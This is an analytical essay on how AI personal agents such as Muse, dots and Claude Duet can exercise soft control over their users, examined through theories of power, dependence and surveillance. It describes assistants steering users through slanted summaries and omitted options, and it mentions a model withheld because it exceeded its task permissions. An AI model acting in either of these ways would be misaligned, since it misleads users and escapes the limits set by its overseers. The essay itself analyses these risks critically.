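# Soft control by AI assistants that manage daily life: power, dependence and autonomy

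## Assistants that manage daily life

A personal AI agent is a program with access to someone's email, calendar and other accounts that plans and carries out tasks across them, sometimes before anyone asks. It uses a language model, as chatbots such as ChatGPT do, but also has a memory and permission to act. Since autumn 2026, several of the largest technology companies have offered such agents to the general public, mainly as a way to save time, which they probably will do for many people. But an agent that sorts the mail, plans the week and does the shopping also filters much of what its user reads, buys and answers. This lets the company running it exercise soft control, which means steering what people do, believe or want by arranging options, explanations and suggestions, without force or threat. Such steering can also happen without anyone at the company intending it, which makes it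 harder to spot.

### The products of autumn 2026

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released its agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026, at first only to adults in the United States (Associated Press, 2026). People downloaded it millions of times in its first weeks, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. On 29 September, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced agents called dots. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed with a preview of Claude Duet on 21 October, according to its *Release notes* (2026). Google competes with Gemini Spark, which is described as "your 24/7 personal AI agent" in a quotation in The Indian Express. Gemini Spark is unrelated to Muse Spark, the Meta model that Muse runs on.

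Muse, dots and Duet each run on their own computer in the cloud, with their own browser, so they keep working when the user's phone is off. Users write to them much as they would to a colleague, and Muse users can also name their assistant, give it an avatar and choose how it communicates, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

An agent's reading access depends on which accounts the user connects. Muse can connect to Meta's own apps, Google Workspace (which includes Gmail and Google Calendar), Ticketmaster, OpenTable, Spotify and Apple Health, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent*. It can also build its own connections to other services that have a public interface for outside programs. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says the user decides whether Muse may only read email or may also send it. Dots can work with more than 4,000 apps,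 as Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports, and Duet with more than 6,000. Both carry over the connections that a user has already made in ChatGPT or Claude. More access makes an agent more useful, and Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president for AI products, told Engadget that users have to "get more and more comfortable with giving it access to more".

The agents also keep what they learn. Muse can act on a detail that its user mentioned once, and the user can tell it to forget specific things. Dots give users less control over what is remembered. When someone disconnects an app, the dot gets no new data from it but keeps what it has already saved, and users could not view or edit those memories individually at launch, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* found in OpenAI's help pages. In December, deleting the dot was still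 the only way to clear what it had retained, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*.

All three assistants act without a prompt. Muse makes suggestions and keeps working on a goal once the user has stated it. Meta's examples include turning a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, and checking friends' dietary restrictions before dinner party invitations go out. A dot does what OpenAI calls proactive research, in which it looks through the connected accounts for useful updates and writes private notes. The tools it uses for this can read but cannot send a message, change anything in an app or operate a browser. OpenAI highlights the case of a tester who had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. The dot found the omission, prepared the invoice and sent it once the tester approved. Duet sends a briefing every morning and then checks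 the connected accounts every few hours. Users can set how often it messages them and about what, according to Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*.

The companies require the user's approval for a short list of actions. Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something, but completes what Meta considers "low-risk" tasks without asking. Duet should ask before sending a message, making a payment, signing a document or deleting anything, according to the Anthropic statement in ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026). Anthropic also bars it from trading stocks and moving money between accounts, even if the user approves. A classifier, a second program that screens proposed steps, handles approval for other actions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) reports that Dots start with OpenAI's built-in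 rules, and that users can add their own rules to allow an action, require approval for it or block it.

Some of these limits hold more firmly than others. A dot doing proactive research has no tool with which to send an email, so it doesn't much matter how the model behaves. A rule to stop and ask before an important step is softer, because something has to classify the step as important first, and the model has to comply. This is a live problem. On the day before OpenAI launched dots, one of its safety executives explained why the company was holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra: it had fallen slightly short of OpenAI's standard for keeping to the task and the permissions it was given, as CBS News reported. (Dots launched on an older model, GPT-6 Astra.)

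The provider, meaning the company that trains or runs the assistant and can change how it behaves, can also change when the assistant asks for permission. In December OpenAI announced that dots had become "less likely to ask for permission you've already given", while still checking before important actions, according to a post quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026). Most users will presumably welcome not having to approve the same grocery order every week. But OpenAI changed how readily dots treat an earlier approval as covering a later case, and it did so for all users at once.

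Muse is mostly free, with subscriptions for people who want more. Meta says that it keeps Muse conversations out of its advertising systems, but concedes that activity such as shopping could "indirectly" influence the ads a person sees. Dots come with paid ChatGPT plans. At launch, the cheapest individual plan with a dot cost $100 a month, but the $20 Plus plan has also included one since 2 December. OpenAI's European privacy policy provides for personalised ads on the Free and Go plans, but OpenAI has not announced dots for either plan. Duet is part of Anthropic's paid Pro and Max plans, and Anthropic's *New connectors in Claude for everyday life* promises no ads or paid placements in Claude.

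### What counts as an assistant

Researchers had described this sort of product well before it reached the app stores. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) define an advanced AI assistant as a software agent that people can instruct in ordinary language, and whose job is to plan a series of steps and carry them out for its user, in one or more domains and "in line with the user's expectations". Most of the group worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research, so the definition comes from inside the industry.

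An assistant plans and executes, unlike a chatbot that only answers, and acting on someone's behalf makes it a delegate. The clause about expectations is awkward. It seems meant to tie the assistant to its user, and it does so for a single errand, such as booking the aisle seat the user expected. Over a year of daily use the tie gets looser, because the assistant has helped form what the user expects. If it has proposed most of someone's dinners since January, the fact that its December proposals match her expectations is weak evidence that it is following her.

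The definition also covers an agent that only books flights, but soft control is mostly a worry about all-managing assistants. An all-managing assistant is an AI system that has standing access to a person's accounts and plans, explains, suggests and acts across many parts of life. Standing access persists between requests. Muse fits this description well, and so does a dot connected to someone's private accounts. Duet fits less well for now, since Anthropic aims it at professionals and small-business owners and admits that it is weaker at personal errands such as booking tickets. Gabriel and colleagues expected assistants to spread in this way, with people turning to them even for "choosing life goals". They argued that a good relationship with an assistant should preserve the user's autonomy and not rest on unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence.

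### The providers' case

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the broadest case for such assistants in a 6,500-word essay in August 2026. He wrote that everyone will have an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about" and works around the clock on relationships, health, career, finances, the household and hobbies. He said it will free up time for what people enjoy and let them accomplish more. The Associated Press noted that critics had derided the essay as fantastical. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows* reports a similar ambition at OpenAI, where Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees the core product, told the Financial Times that he wants a personal agent capable of "helping you across everything in your life".

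In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* (2025), the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo pointed out that a chatbot still requires its users to give specific instructions and understand what the AI can do, so people who already know what to ask for get the most out of it. Besides saving time, an agent that takes the initiative could help everyone else, including someone who doesn't know that she is owed a refund. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared handing work to a dot with handing it to "a chief of staff that you work with". Few people have ever had a chief of staff, and those who do seem to find it worth a salary. If $20 a month buys even a poor version, that is a real gain for many people.

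But Altman's comparison implies more than his point required. A chief of staff decides which papers reach the boss, who gets a meeting and how files are summarized. Simo's argument has a similar drawback, because users no longer have to know what to ask when the software chooses what to raise.

### Organising, explaining, shaping preferences

An all-managing assistant can influence its user through three functions, and it helps to keep them apart, because the evidence for each is different.

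Organising determines what comes to the user's attention and when. Duet's morning briefing does almost nothing else, and Anthropic advertises Duet as a way to "prioritise where to spend your time and energy". Explaining determines what something means to the user. The assistant reduces a long email thread, a contract or an insurer's letter to a few lines, and the user acts on that summary. Both are advertised features, and each happens at a specific moment, so one could in principle check it later by comparing the briefing with the inbox or the summary with the letter.

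Shaping preferences means changing what a person wants, as opposed to serving what she already wants. None of the providers lists this as a feature, but it may happen as a by-product of suggestions that each look like good service. For example, two hundred menus, each proposed to suit her taste, may gradually change it. Suggestions can also be slanted without anyone planning it. The Indian Express reported that Amazon blocked Muse from its shopping site soon after the launch, citing privacy and security risks. What Muse can find for its users therefore depends partly on a dispute between two companies.

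The approval rules barely cover these functions. They apply to sending, paying, signing and deleting, and an agent does none of those when it picks six emails out of forty for the briefing, or puts the cost of something in the first line of a summary and the benefit in the last. Users do have some ways to check or control what the agent does. Duet's frequency and topic settings give them direct control over organising, Muse shows a complete record of what it has done and plans to do, and OpenAI has promised a view of what a dot is monitoring. But a record of actions is unlikely to show the email that the agent passed over. Anthropic acknowledges that Duet can misread a thread or get urgency wrong, and Engadget quotes the company as "continuing to test its judgment about when to message you", with further tuning to follow from testers' comments. This is ordinary product development, but it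 also means that someone at the provider is adjusting what gets to interrupt all users.

### One week with an assistant

The later arguments use the invented example of Denise, who is in her fifties and works full time. She has connected her email, calendar and grocery account to an all-managing assistant with roughly the permissions described above.

On Sunday evening the assistant plans Denise's week. It books the dentist for Tuesday, blocks out Wednesday morning for a report that is due, and leaves out Thursday's choir rehearsal, which she has missed twice in a row. It fills a grocery basket with mostly the same items as last week, adding two ready meals because the week looks full. Her town is about to vote on whether to borrow money to rebuild the public swimming pool, and she asks what the question is about. The assistant summarizes the three-page official text in four sentences, beginning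 with what the loan would add to her property tax. Her sister has also sent a message asking whether Denise will come in March to help clear their mother's flat. The assistant drafts a warm reply that puts off the decision until work calms down, and Denise changes one word and sends it.

Denise approved the groceries and the reply, but the plan and the summary didn't need her approval. Nothing has obviously gone wrong. The plan is sensible, the four-sentence summary may be accurate, and the reply may be kinder than the one she would have written at ten at night. But each job had other reasonable versions, and Denise, who was tired, saw only one of each. The plan could have kept the choir in, the summary could have opened with the children who have nowhere to swim, and the drafted reply could have been a yes.

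Describing what happens to Denise next requires distinguishing reliance, dependence and autonomy, which everyday speech blurs. Reliance is using the assistant for a task, whether or not one could do without it, so Denise relies on hers from the first grocery order. Dependence is reliance that has become hard or harmful to end because skill, confidence, records or alternatives have been lost. Denise depends on the assistant if, in two years, she keeps no calendar of her own and the only list of her family's allergies is in the assistant's memory, which she can't open. Autonomy is governing one's life by one's own beliefs and values. Reliance need not reduce it. If Denise hands over the shopping to free her Thursdays for singing, she is arguably more in charge of her life than before, which is what providers say their products achieve. It is less clear whether she has kept her autonomy if rehearsals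 stay out of the plan and, a year later, she no longer wishes she were going.

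## Kinds of power and kinds of dependence

If Denise stops wanting to sing, it isn't obvious that anyone has exercised power over her. Nobody gave her an order, and she never lost an argument with the assistant. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether someone can exercise power when nobody visibly loses.

### Winning, setting the agenda, forming wants

In *Power: A Radical View* (second edition, 2005), the political theorist Steven Lukes describes three dimensions of power: winning decisions, setting the agenda and shaping what people want.

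Robert Dahl, who studied local politics in New Haven, defined power this way: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. To find out who had power, he went through individual decisions, noted whose proposals passed and whose failed, and counted each participant's successes. This method requires an open disagreement, such as when Denise asks the assistant to move $200 out of her savings to pay the dentist and it refuses because the provider forbids transfers, as Anthropic does for Duet. The provider gets its way, but Denise knows this, and she can open her bank's app and move the money herself.

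Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that powerful groups often don't need to win, because they can keep a question from coming up. The missing choir rehearsal fits this description. Denise's plan lists nothing for Thursday evening, so she never decides to stay at home. Bachrach and Baratz still required a grievance, even if only a hidden one that an investigator could uncover. Denise may well have one, since she might say she minded missing choir if a friend asked her on Friday.

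Lukes thinks this leaves out what he calls "the supreme exercise of power", which is getting people to have the desires one wants them to have. Denise, who a year later no longer misses the choir, could be an example. An observer would find no conflict, so Lukes speaks of a latent conflict between the interests of the powerful and the "real interests" of people who may not be aware of them. Nelson Polsby, a colleague of Dahl's, had already objected to this kind of idea because an analyst who gets to assign real interests can accuse anyone who disagrees of false consciousness. That is a fair worry here, since people with full-time jobs often drop out of choirs. Lukes answers that claims about real interests rest on hypotheses that evidence can support or refute. In Denise's case, the hypothesis is that she would still want to sing if her plans had kept listing the rehearsals. A provider could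 test this by listing rehearsals for some users and not for others, but Denise has no way to test it herself.

It is also hard to see who gains from Denise staying at home. Lukes originally wrote that A exercises power over B by affecting B in a way contrary to B's interests, and someone who does that usually has a motive. He later called this definition a mistake, because power is a capacity that its holder may never use and people can be powerful by advancing the interests of others. The corrected version suits an assistant better, since most of what it does for Denise probably helps her, and it used the same ability to book the dentist as to leave out the choir.

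### Power in the middle

Lukes concedes that his original account dealt with pairs in which one side has power and the other does not. Denise's assistant stands between her and many other people, including her sister, the supermarket and the town officials who wrote the ballot text. The philosopher Seth Lazar developed an account of power for such intermediaries in *Lecture I: Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024). He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options, beliefs and desires. An intermediary conveys communication or action between people, so it partly makes up their relationship. Some intermediaries only pass things along, but search engines, social networks and AI agents can monitor and change what passes through them.

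Lazar separates three effects, one of which is that whoever designs or runs an intermediary gets power over the people who use it. In one of his examples, Meta could have made a rule against groping other people's avatars in its virtual world, Horizon. Instead, it built in a boundary that makes it impossible to come that close. Few people would object to this boundary, but the technique works for any behaviour, and it leaves users with no rule to disobey.

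An intermediary also changes the power its users have over one another. Denise's sister receives a warm message that puts her off until work calms down, and she can't tell how much of the warmth came from Denise. A seller who works out what makes an assistant recommend a product gains an edge over every customer who relies on it. The last effect Lazar describes is a slower change in the institutions and habits that grow out of people's relationships. If assistants leave poorly attended evening activities out of thousands of calendars, the choir may fold, which would also affect members who never had an assistant.

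Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, distinguish a representative, who acts for one side as a lawyer should, from a go-between, who moves between the sides as a matchmaker does. A go-between can be honest, but they predicted that the first successful agents would be go-betweens that large platforms control and run for their own benefit. They published the paper more than a year before Muse came out and based the prediction on how search engines, shops and social networks had behaved. Some products of 2026 fit the prediction better than others. Muse comes from an advertising company, while Anthropic has promised to keep paid placements out of Claude. Subscriptions remove one reason to favour merchants over users, but a provider that relies on them still gains when its customers find it hard to leave.

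### Power as the other side of dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, built a whole theory of power on how hard it is to leave. He thought it was a mistake to call a person or group powerful without saying over whom, because power belongs to a relationship. B depends on A more when B has more at stake in things that A can provide or withhold. B depends on A less when B can get those things elsewhere, and the cost of getting them elsewhere counts. Emerson then defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could potentially overcome, and set the two equal:

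power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B's power over A likewise equals A's dependence on B, and A's advantage is the difference between the two powers. Emerson did not give a formula for combining stakes and alternatives, because he considered that an empirical question. His theory therefore predicts which way power will move, but not by how much.

One way to measure it for Denise is to ask how much worse the service could get before leaving became worth the trouble. The numbers below are invented, with her time valued at $20 an hour and the cost of leaving spread over a year.

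| | First month | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| How much better the assistant is than her next-best option | $10 a month | $25 a month |
| Time needed to leave | 3 hours | 40 hours |
| Cost of leaving, spread over a year | $5 a month | about $67 a month |
| Worsening she would put up with | $15 a month | about $92 a month |

In her first month with the assistant, Denise still remembers how she used to do things. Her old calendar is only slightly out of date, and she could disconnect her accounts in an evening. Two years later, the assistant has a record of which brands upset her stomach and which cousin not to seat next to her sister. Kapoor and colleagues expected this kind of information to lock users in, because it makes the service much better than anything a new competitor could offer. To leave, Denise would also have to rebuild her calendar, reconnect every account and work out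 what else the assistant had been handling.

On these numbers, the provider's power over Denise has grown about sixfold, even if it never raises the price. Emerson deliberately didn't tie power to one kind of demand. The provider could use the $92 to get her to accept a higher subscription price, looser approval rules or ready meals from a supplier that pays to be in the basket. But its dependence on her has hardly changed, since she is still one of many subscribers.

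Emerson listed four ways to restore the balance. The weaker party can care less about what the stronger one provides, find other sources, give the stronger party more reason to value the relationship, or join with others so that the stronger party has no alternatives. Denise can find other sources, for instance by keeping her own calendar. She can't do much to make a large company value her in particular, but a million customers could make it value them by threatening to leave together.

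Denise might also adjust to the imbalance without reducing it. Emerson called this cost reduction and gave the example of an unpopular girl who relaxes her moral views to keep seeing a boy who presses her for sex. Giving in then hurts her less, but she is just as exposed to his next demand. Denise could similarly conclude that she never much liked going out on Thursdays. This complicates Lukes's point about desires, because a person's wants can change to suit the stronger party even if that party does nothing to shape them.

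The evidence for the theory comes mainly from small groups. In two experiments Emerson reported, people conformed more to a group when they had more invested in it, and less when other groups accepted them. It seems reasonable to expect something similar with customers and companies, but the experiments didn't test that. People also have to notice an influence to resist it. Denise can refuse a price rise, but she won't resist a slanted summary of the swimming pool question if she thinks it is neutral. The $92 covers only what she would knowingly put up with.

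### Four kinds of dependence

Forty hours is also a poor measure of some of what Denise would lose. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) separates emotional dependence, where parting with an assistant is emotionally difficult or even impossible, from material dependence, where leaving is hard for other reasons. Material dependence can be practical, or it can involve skill, or knowledge and judgement. Treating these separately helps because they have different remedies.

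Practical dependence concerns records and access. For example, an assistant might hold the only list of a family's allergies, and the grocery account, the dentist's booking system and the school portal might all run through it. Ending this dependence takes time and some money, most of which a good export button would save. The dependence can be much worse when someone has given up an alternative that won't be available again. Manzini and colleagues imagine a visually impaired person who doesn't sign up for a programme that would help them get around the city, because the assistant already does this. If the developer later drops the feature, that person has neither the assistant's help nor the programme's.

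After two years with an assistant, Denise may be slow at planning a week and clumsy at writing a difficult message. Exporting her data would not restore these skills, and regaining them would take practice and some bad weeks. We would need experiments to find out how much skill people lose this way. Denise may also be happy to lose some skills, since few people miss comparing grocery prices.

Dependence for knowledge and judgement means that Denise can no longer tell what is going on, or what to make of it, without the assistant. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks an assistant when to leave for the next meeting. The assistant finds the meeting, the address and the route, so the user never opens the calendar, the email or the map. This avoids a lot of distraction, but the user no longer takes part in connecting those pieces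 of information. Two years of summaries could leave Denise unsure what her insurance covers or how the town pays for things. To end this dependence, she would have to read the originals again and decide which ones to trust. She might not see the need, because not knowing what a summary left out is harder to notice than not knowing how to cook.

Someone who depends on an assistant emotionally would feel grief or loneliness at losing it. When the company Luka removed some features from its Replika companions in early 2023, users described it as losing a best friend, or said that their partner had "got a lobotomy". Manzini and colleagues argue that people can become attached to any conversational assistant, including one built for productivity, so the same could happen with Denise's assistant, which mostly orders food. Moving the records to a competitor would do little for someone who misses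 the original assistant.

Because one general assistant serves so many purposes, a single failure could cause several of these harms at once. If the provider closed Denise's account, she would lose her records just when she had to start planning her week by herself.

### Who holds the power

Denise would probably say that the assistant decides what goes into her week. Asking who could change next Sunday's plan without consulting her is a more useful way to find out who holds the power.

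In a sense, the model itself could hold power. It may have left out the choir because of a pattern in its training that nobody at the company chose. Lazar holds that an intermediary's power normally, though not always, belongs to the people who design or deploy it. This seems right as long as the provider can notice such a pattern and correct it. It is less convincing if a model doesn't reliably keep to its permissions, which was the reason OpenAI gave for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

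The provider can change the plan for everyone at once, as OpenAI did when it made dots less likely to ask for permission again. Kapoor and colleagues expect agents to give platform companies more power by reaching more people, handling more important matters and covering more kinds of activity. They add that the companies' chief executives ultimately have control.

Advertisers and merchants mostly reach Denise through the provider. The provider could favour its own products, or those of sellers who buy advertising or share their revenue. A small grocer whose customers all order through assistants depends on the provider at least as much as Denise does. Amazon is less dependent and was able to shut Muse out of its site. Emerson's rule about asking "over whom" is useful here because the same provider can be strong against the grocer and weak against Amazon.

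Governments can give the provider orders. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority told Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy. The authority said the service had no age checks and gave replies that conflicted with safeguards for children. That order was meant to protect people, but a government could also order a provider to keep a subject out of everyone's morning briefing. Kapoor and colleagues warn that the techniques developers use to make models follow rules will enforce those rules on most ordinary users, whether or not the rules are legitimate. Switching to a competitor wouldn't help Denise if every provider in the country had received the same order.

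Merchants and governments therefore mainly reach Denise through the provider, which is usually the most important holder of power. Whether the provider dominates her even if it always treats her well is a question for political theory. Kapoor and colleagues prefer "agent advocates", which run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud and serve only the user. These would remove much of the provider's power over Denise, but she could still forget how to plan a week, even if nobody else controlled her assistant.

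### Doctors, maps and banks

People already depend on doctors, maps and banks, mostly without harm, so it isn't obvious why depending on an assistant should be different. Denise can't read an X-ray, and she would struggle to pay her bills if her bank disappeared. Worry about dependence is also very old. Schiller and colleagues recall Plato's story of King Thamus, who feared that people would depend on writing and that it would give them reminders instead of memory. Hardly anyone today would give up writing to get that memory back.

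*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) helps explain why such dependence can be good. It describes a person's freedom as the range of things she could do or be, given her resources, abilities and the society she lives in. A system truly assists her when it helps her advance the plans that matter to her while respecting her basic rights. On this view, a blind person who can cross a city only with an app may be freer than she was without it.

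So the rules around dependence do much to determine whether it is a problem. Earp and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, point out that human relationships such as teacher and student, or employer and employee, come with norms about what each side may do. Doctors and therapists have a duty of care towards the people who depend on them. Manzini and colleagues think the reasons behind this duty plausibly apply to AI developers once people depend on assistants in many parts of life, though they don't claim that the same framework applies directly. It isn't clear which role's norms should apply to an all-managing assistant, because it may act as secretary, adviser and confidant within the same hour.

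Maps are a better comparison for the providers, because a map app may belong to an advertising company and owe its users no special duty, and most people still use one happily. But a map covers a small part of life, and a driver usually notices when it has sent her the wrong way. Denise gets no comparable sign when a summary starts with the wrong sentence.

Denise can also check her doctor's advice with another doctor, and the first doctor doesn't control whether she finds the second. An assistant might have that control. If Denise asks it to compare assistants, or if it decides whether the email announcing its own price rise belongs in her morning briefing, the provider she depends on also influences which alternatives she sees. In Emerson's theory, those alternatives limit the provider's power. Denise could protect herself fairly easily by searching for competitors in an ordinary browser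 or asking a friend who uses a different assistant.

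## How soft control differs from surveillance

Soft control can occur even when a person's data stays private. If nobody at the provider had ever seen Denise's messages, she would still have missed choir, because the assistant left it out of her week. Privacy is the more obvious worry about a program that reads someone's email. When Muse came out, Engadget expected some people to hesitate before sharing so much of their lives with Meta, which had recently faced a privacy backlash over its AI glasses.

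Surveillance concerns what others know about a person, while soft control concerns what they do to her options, beliefs and wants. The two usually occur together, but *‘Hypernudge’*, by the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2017), offers a way to distinguish them. Yeung starts from the idea that any control system has three parts: a way of gathering information, a target, and a way of changing behaviour to meet the target. In a heating system, these are the thermometer, the temperature setting and the boiler. Surveillance corresponds to the thermometer and soft control to the boiler. Each can occur without the other, since someone can read a thermometer without acting on it and can heat a house without having one.

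### Four cases

*Surveillance* (David Lyon, 2022) reports that San Francisco newspapers complained in the 1890s that telephone operators were listening to people's calls. An operator who listened and kept quiet learned a lot about the callers without changing what they did. A provider could also watch without steering by keeping a copy of Denise's email and never using it. Her Sunday plan would be the same, but she could still reasonably object, because someone might steal the copy or the provider might use it later.

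An assistant can also steer people without watching them. A speed hump slows every car that crosses it, including ambulances, and nobody needs to know who is driving. The equivalent for an assistant is one fixed default for everybody. Suppose the provider has its assistants begin every summary of a public vote with the cost. In Denise's town, 3,000 people read such a summary before voting on the swimming pool, and the opening sentence moves 4 in every 100 of them from yes to no. Those 120 people would turn a win by 200 votes into a loss by 40. The numbers are invented, but the provider could decide a vote this way without knowing who the 120 were, or even that the town was holding a vote. Yeung points out that a speed hump affects one or two cars at a time, while a single change at Facebook can affect millions of people at once.

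Assistants that manage daily life mostly combine surveillance with soft control. Denise's assistant put two ready meals in her basket because it had read her calendar and the week looked full. If she deletes them, it can try something else next Sunday. Yeung gives the example of Google Maps, which suggests a route, tracks the car and recalculates the route when the driver ignores a turn.

The hardest case is an assistant that runs only on Denise's phone. Her email never leaves the phone, and the provider doesn't even learn how often she opens the morning briefing. The assistant still picks six emails out of forty and leaves out the choir, because the provider trained the model before she installed it. The provider can also change how the assistant picks emails with the next update. People normally object to surveillance because somebody else gains knowledge of them, and here nobody does,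 though one could argue that the phone itself is watching her, since Lyon allows that surveillance can happen without anyone paying attention to a particular person. The agent advocates that Kapoor and colleagues propose would therefore have to serve only the user, in addition to running on the user's own hardware.

### From the watchtower to the feedback loop

Michel Foucault's *Discipline & Punish* (1995, first published in French in 1975) gives the best-known account of how watching can change people. It describes the Panopticon, a prison designed by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. The cells form a ring around a central tower, and each has a window on both sides, so that anyone in the tower sees the inmate against the light. Blinds and zigzag openings hide the guard. Bentham wanted the guard's power to be "visible and unverifiable", meaning that the inmate always sees the tower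 but can never tell whether anyone is looking. He therefore behaves as though someone were, even when the tower is empty, and in Foucault's words becomes "the principle of his own subjection".

The watching Foucault describes steers an inmate through his own awareness, since he has to know the rules and know that someone may be looking. Denise might experience a mild version of this if she stopped writing frankly to her sister because the assistant reads the thread. But she wasn't restraining herself when she missed her rehearsal, and missing it didn't depend on her believing that anyone was watching. A Panopticon would fail if its inmates had never heard of the guard, whereas a slanted summary probably works better on a reader who doesn't suspect the slant.

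In *Postscript on the Societies of Control* (1990), the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze argued that Foucault's enclosed institutions, such as prisons, schools and factories, were giving way to looser forms of control. He compared these institutions to moulds that press people into a fixed shape, whereas control works by modulation, "like a self-deforming cast" that keeps changing. For instance, continuous assessment replaces the examination, and pay that varies with merit replaces the factory wage. Deleuze took his clearest example from his colleague Félix Guattari, who imagined a city where people open barriers with an electronic card that might not work on some days or at certain hours. Deleuze thought the barrier mattered less than the computer behind it, which tracks everyone's position and adjusts their access.

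Deleuze therefore describes both watching and steering, but emphasizes steering. He calls his examples "very small", and the essay is a sketch that offers little evidence. A person whose card doesn't open a barrier knows that something has stopped her, but Denise's assistant can keep her from the rehearsal by not mentioning it.

Yeung wrote about this less obvious kind of steering. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that predictably alters choices while leaving every option open, such as putting the salad in front of the lasagne in a cafeteria. This arrangement is the same for everyone until somebody moves the dishes. A hypernudge uses data to rearrange the options continually, and Yeung describes three flows of information that sustain it. The options change in response to what the individual does. Data about her also goes back to the designer, who can reuse it elsewhere. Finally,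 the options change with trends across all users.

An assistant that ran only on Denise's phone could still adapt to her, but the provider would get no data back and couldn't learn from other users' phones which arrangements work. This would make the steering cruder, though the provider could still test a new version on paid volunteers and then send it to everyone.

Yeung's main examples were search engines and Facebook's News Feed. At the time, the average Facebook user had access to about 1,500 posts a day and looked at about 300, so most people saw only what the ranking system put near the top. Facebook typically changed that system two or three times a week. Yeung calls hypernudges extraordinarily powerful, but she infers this from how they work and from research on how people make decisions, without measuring their effect. She contrasts them with the Panopticon, which depends on people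 not knowing whether they are being watched, but still calls them a form of "surveillant control" because they need a steady supply of personal data.

The social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff links watching and steering even more closely. She uses "surveillance capitalism" to mean a system in which companies profit from data about what people do. In *All-seeing glass eye*, an extract from her book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she calls the network of connected devices Big Other and writes that it "renders, monitors, computes, and modifies human behavior". This gives companies what she calls instrumentarian power, the power to use people's behaviour for the companies' own ends. She says that this power combines "knowing and doing", so it covers both watching people and steering them.

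Zuboff thinks Big Other is indifferent to what people's experiences mean to them, so long as it can record and use their behaviour. That plausibly describes a system that counts clicks, but it fits an assistant poorly. An assistant can't draft Denise's reply about clearing her mother's flat without processing what the message means. The provider may be as indifferent to Denise as Zuboff says, but its product can work on her reasons and feelings, which gives it more ways to steer her than a record of her clicks would.

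### Is it only a difference of emphasis?

Lyon's work provides the strongest objection to distinguishing soft control from surveillance. His 2007 definition, one of the standard ones in the study of surveillance, describes it as regular, organised attention to details about people "for the purposes of influence, management, protection or direction". On this view, a provider that reads Denise's calendar to plan her week is conducting surveillance in the full sense, and soft control is simply surveillance that has achieved its purpose. Lyon also observes that digital surveillance is "tending towards supervision", by which he means directing an activity as well as observing it. The assistants on sale seem to support his view, since nearly everything they suggest draws on the user's accounts.

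But Lyon himself says that his definition covers both a practice, paying attention to personal details, and its purposes, which include influence. A company that tracks someone for a year without changing anything she buys or thinks has still put her under surveillance. And the rule that every summary should begin with the cost influences people without anyone attending to their personal details, so Lyon's definition doesn't cover it. Since some soft control involves no surveillance, soft control can't just be successful surveillance.

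In June 2026, Meta announced that it would use information other businesses send it about their customers to help shape the responses of Meta AI, its general chatbot, as well as the ads people see. Meta said it was not collecting any new kind of data. eWeek's *Meta AI Expands Use of Business-Shared Data for Personalized Responses* reports that Meta also removed a control that let users disconnect this information from their accounts. Meta watched people who had never used that control about as much as before, but it gained more means of steering them. The announcement was about Meta AI, so it isn't evidence of how Muse works.

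The objection is partly right. Today, a product like Muse or a dot both watches and steers its user, and cutting off the data would weaken much of the steering. The distinction between surveillance and soft control matters most when someone has to choose a remedy.

### What privacy remedies can reach

A privacy rule that barred the provider from collecting any data about Denise would have quite different effects in the four cases.

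| What the provider does | Effect of a perfect privacy rule |
|---|---|
| Stores her email and never uses it | The practice ends |
| Gives every user the same cost-first summary | None |
| Plans her week from her calendar | The plan becomes generic, but the provider still shapes it |
| Supplies an assistant that runs only on her phone | None, because the provider already collects nothing |

Real remedies are weaker than this. Encryption keeps thieves and other outsiders from reading Denise's email, but the assistant must read it to summarize it, so encryption doesn't affect what goes into the summary. Data minimisation, which means collecting only what a task requires, helps more. A provider that doesn't know Denise is short of money can't time an offer to the week before payday, but it can still give everyone the same slanted default. Minimisation can also make the assistant less useful.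 If it doesn't know about the report due on Wednesday morning, it may book the dentist for then.

Consent has well-known problems even as a protection for privacy. Yeung cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy one meets online would take 244 hours a year. Companies also find new uses for data after collecting it, and nobody can agree in advance to a use the company hasn't thought of. Facebook once altered the News Feeds of nearly 700,000 people to test whether the emotions in them would spread. It claimed that these people had consented by accepting its terms of service, but Yeung doubts that either they or Facebook had such an experiment in mind at the time.

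Yeung argues that agreeing to share data isn't the same as agreeing to what a company then does with it, particularly if that involves deception. She imagines a cafeteria manager who puts up a sign explaining that the healthier dishes are at the front to help people choose them. The sign may well answer the complaint about hidden influence, but it probably also makes the arrangement less effective. She also imagines Facebook announcing that its feed favours certain political candidates. People who read that and stayed might count as having consented, but most people don't read such notices. Denise is worse off than the people in either example, because no notice tells her that the assistant leaves out choir rehearsals. She tapped "allow" when the assistant asked to see her calendar. That let it read the calendar, but it is hard to argue that she also agreed to a policy of leaving out whatever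 she had missed twice.

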